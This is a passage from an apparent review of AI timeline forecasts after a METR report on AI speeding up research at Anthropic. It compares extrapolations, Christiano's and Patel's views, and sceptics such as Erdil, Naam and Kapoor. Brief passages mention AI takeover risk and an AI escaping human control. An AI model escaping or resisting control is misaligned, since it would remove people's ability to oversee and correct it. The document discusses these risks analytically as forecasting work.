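| Extending the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
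| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

Most of the simple extrapolations leave out further acceleration, so their dates could be too late. But staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, which would make the mid-2028 estimate too early. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted some of the details.

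The February date comes from a very unusual set of runs. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The group kept only the runs with that speed-up. In the typical remaining run, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September 2026. When the group also required that the speed-up in May be only 1.2 times, the predicted date moved later.

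The step from a faster pace to a Superhuman AI Researcher is the weakest. AI could make progress 1.7 times as fast by choosing better experiments, or by letting people run many more experiments of their own choice. In the forecast runs that pass the speed filter, AI usually has good taste in experiments, so the filter selects for taste as well as speed. But METR doubted that AI could yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. If the speed-up comes mainly from faster coding, a Superhuman AI Researcher could still be years away even if METR is right about the size of the speed-up.

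There is some direct evidence that AI's research taste is improving. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. However, the tests used tasks whose results a computer could check, so they may not predict how well AI would choose expensive experiments.

METR's result was unlikely under the model, which is also a reason to doubt METR's estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that METR had a 60% chance of reporting a doubling if AI's true effect was at least 1.7, and a 15% chance if it was smaller. Someone who began with a 4% probability that the true effect was that large should then raise it to only 14%. Lifland and colleagues concluded instead that their model had been wrong, then looked for the error and reached no strong conclusion about it. Doubting the model is reasonable when so many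 of its inputs rest on intuition, but an error in it also makes the filtered model's dates less reliable.

The last step is from a Superhuman AI Researcher to top-expert-dominating AI, which the authors give a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both ends of that range imply a fast takeoff. If a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 75% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year, then a 35% chance of top-expert-dominating AI implies a median gap of about six months between the two milestones, and a 65% chance implies about one month. The 65% figure makes more sense if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives early in the year, as in the filtered runs.

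The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They also assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown. Someone who sees a 30% chance of a slowdown large enough to prevent top-expert-dominating AI in 2027 should lower the 35–65% range to about 25–45%. The authors want a slowdown, ideally an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they hope this assumption proves false.

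### Ahead of the scenario and behind it

The same group has also found that AI is progressing more slowly than in *AI 2027*. In February it estimated the pace at 65% of the scenario's. In August it raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures used. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027.

By November, 19 months after the scenario came out, a world moving at 75% of its pace would have reached the point the scenario describes for June 2026. The scenario places the 1.7-fold speed-up ten months after that, in April 2027.

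The grade and the speed-up can both be right, because the grade averages many different measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that OpenAI's revenue had slightly exceeded the prediction for 2025, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. But scores on a well-known software engineering test had fallen short, reaching 74.5% by the middle of that year instead of the predicted 85%.

AI's effect on research was furthest behind. An article in the newsletter Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own estimate, this effect was only 17% of what the group had predicted. The article argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as test scores and data centre construction, which don't directly show what AI can do in the real world. One of the scenario's authors replied that the leading companies' revenue had since passed the prediction. The group had also lowered its estimate of how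 much AI was helping in early 2025, which made later progress look worse against the scenario.

In August, uplift was still well behind the other measures. By November, the group thought AI's effect on progress was five months ahead. Either AI's contribution grew extremely quickly in the second half of 2026, or the group's earlier estimates and METR's don't measure the same thing. A second METR study using the same methods would help determine which is true.

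### Christiano, Patel and Sentinel

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said, speaking for himself, that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within one year if AI companies didn't slow down. He meant AI that is much better than people at almost everything and that people would have very little chance of controlling. His deadline falls in mid-November 2027. His forecast is similar to the lower end of the AI Futures Project's range, though his milestone is more demanding and his deadline slightly earlier.

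Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover during that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises Christiano's view as a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Christiano wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he argues, China could steal a superintelligence during the explosion, and companies would lose a lot by stopping, even if they saw their AI going wrong.

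In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and "plausibly as early as next year". Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind that autumn after watching AI advance in mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the results. He came to think that AI research has enough automatic checks for AI to make similar advances there. He expects automated research to produce as much progress in one year as was made in the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which is faster than a typical run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation.

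A critic objected that the hard part is turning a vague goal into a score that AI can't cheat, and then getting the data to train on. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) gives examples of such scores, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Patel also argues that real breakthroughs show up on many measures at once. For instance, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images.

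Patel funded and cites a study by the Princeton student Jerry Han that compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in the first stage of training than better designs did. Most of the gains in data came from better filtering and from artificial text. AI researchers do that kind of work themselves, so automated researchers could presumably do it too. But the study used public datasets, so it can't measure how much the leading companies depend on private data from experts in other fields. And although a model's score for predicting text is easy to compute, a company has to train the model first.

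The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). Mowshowitz also moved his forecast earlier, but in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026) he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many forecasters reacted too late and too strongly to METR's report. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing similar progress for months, so the report mostly confirmed what someone who believed them already knew.

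### The case against 2027

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil compared their forecasts in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, gives a 10% to 20% chance of a software-only intelligence explosion within three years. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%, and thinks full automation of AI research is slightly more likely than not in 2027. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of four to nine would be enough to raise Erdil's estimate to 50%.

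Erdil doubts that better AI can keep getting large improvements from a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. METR's report is weak evidence against this view, because Anthropic's computing power kept growing while its progress doubled. Even if METR is right about the doubling, nobody has observed how long progress would keep accelerating without more chips.

Erdil doubts there will be an explosion, but he still expects AI to keep improving. By the end of 2027, he expects AI that can beat any video game on the online store Steam, and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. Since he and Kokotajlo both expect impressive progress next year, many of that year's results will be consistent with both views.

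Ramez Naam also disputes the forecasts. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the *AI 2027* scenario implied time horizons more than 110 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend would predict. If AI were about to replace researchers, the gap between its test scores and its performance on their ordinary work should be narrowing, but according to Naam's figures it is widening.

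This is strong evidence against reading METR's time horizons as the length of job AI can do inside a company. It is weaker evidence against the November forecast, which relies more on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. AI can speed up research by doing many short tasks, but a Superhuman AI Researcher has to manage whole projects without people. The slow growth Naam found therefore matters more for that milestone than for the current speed-up.

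Nathan Lambert's doubts are about the people making the forecasts. In *Where I stand on RSI* (2026), published before METR's report, he argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any worry about AI, and that staff who were already anxious now see thousands of agents doing useful work around them. He also recalls that the main risks people warned of in 2023 and 2024 didn't arrive on schedule.

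That is a good reason to discount the mood inside the companies and perhaps their staff surveys, but it can't explain why their models' scores began rising faster. The forecasting record also only partly supports Lambert. Todd found that taking company leaders' predictions for the next six months and expecting them in six to 18 months instead would have worked pretty well since early 2025. A similar delay would move many forecasts for 2027 into 2028 or 2029.

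### Fast capabilities and slow effects

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three claims that are often made together: that AI will soon automate its own development, that this will quickly lead to superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon afterwards. Each claim covers the direction of change as well as its speed and scale, so a sceptic can accept the direction while doubting the speed.

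Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take such a position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They want institutions to reform, and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

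Their main argument is about the third of Williams's claims, the transformation of society, so it is compatible with an intelligence explosion within a year. A company could automate its research and build top-expert-dominating AI inside its own data centres while hospitals, courts and most other employers worked much as before. Slow economic change in 2027 would therefore be weak evidence that no explosion had happened.

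Kapoor and colleagues disagree more directly with the 2027 forecasts on two other points. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. If choosing research directions is open-ended, full automation will take longer than test scores suggest.

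Their argument about slow effects also assumes that people decide how and when to use AI. It would apply much less to the takeover Christiano fears, because an AI that had escaped human control wouldn't need hospitals or governments to adopt it.
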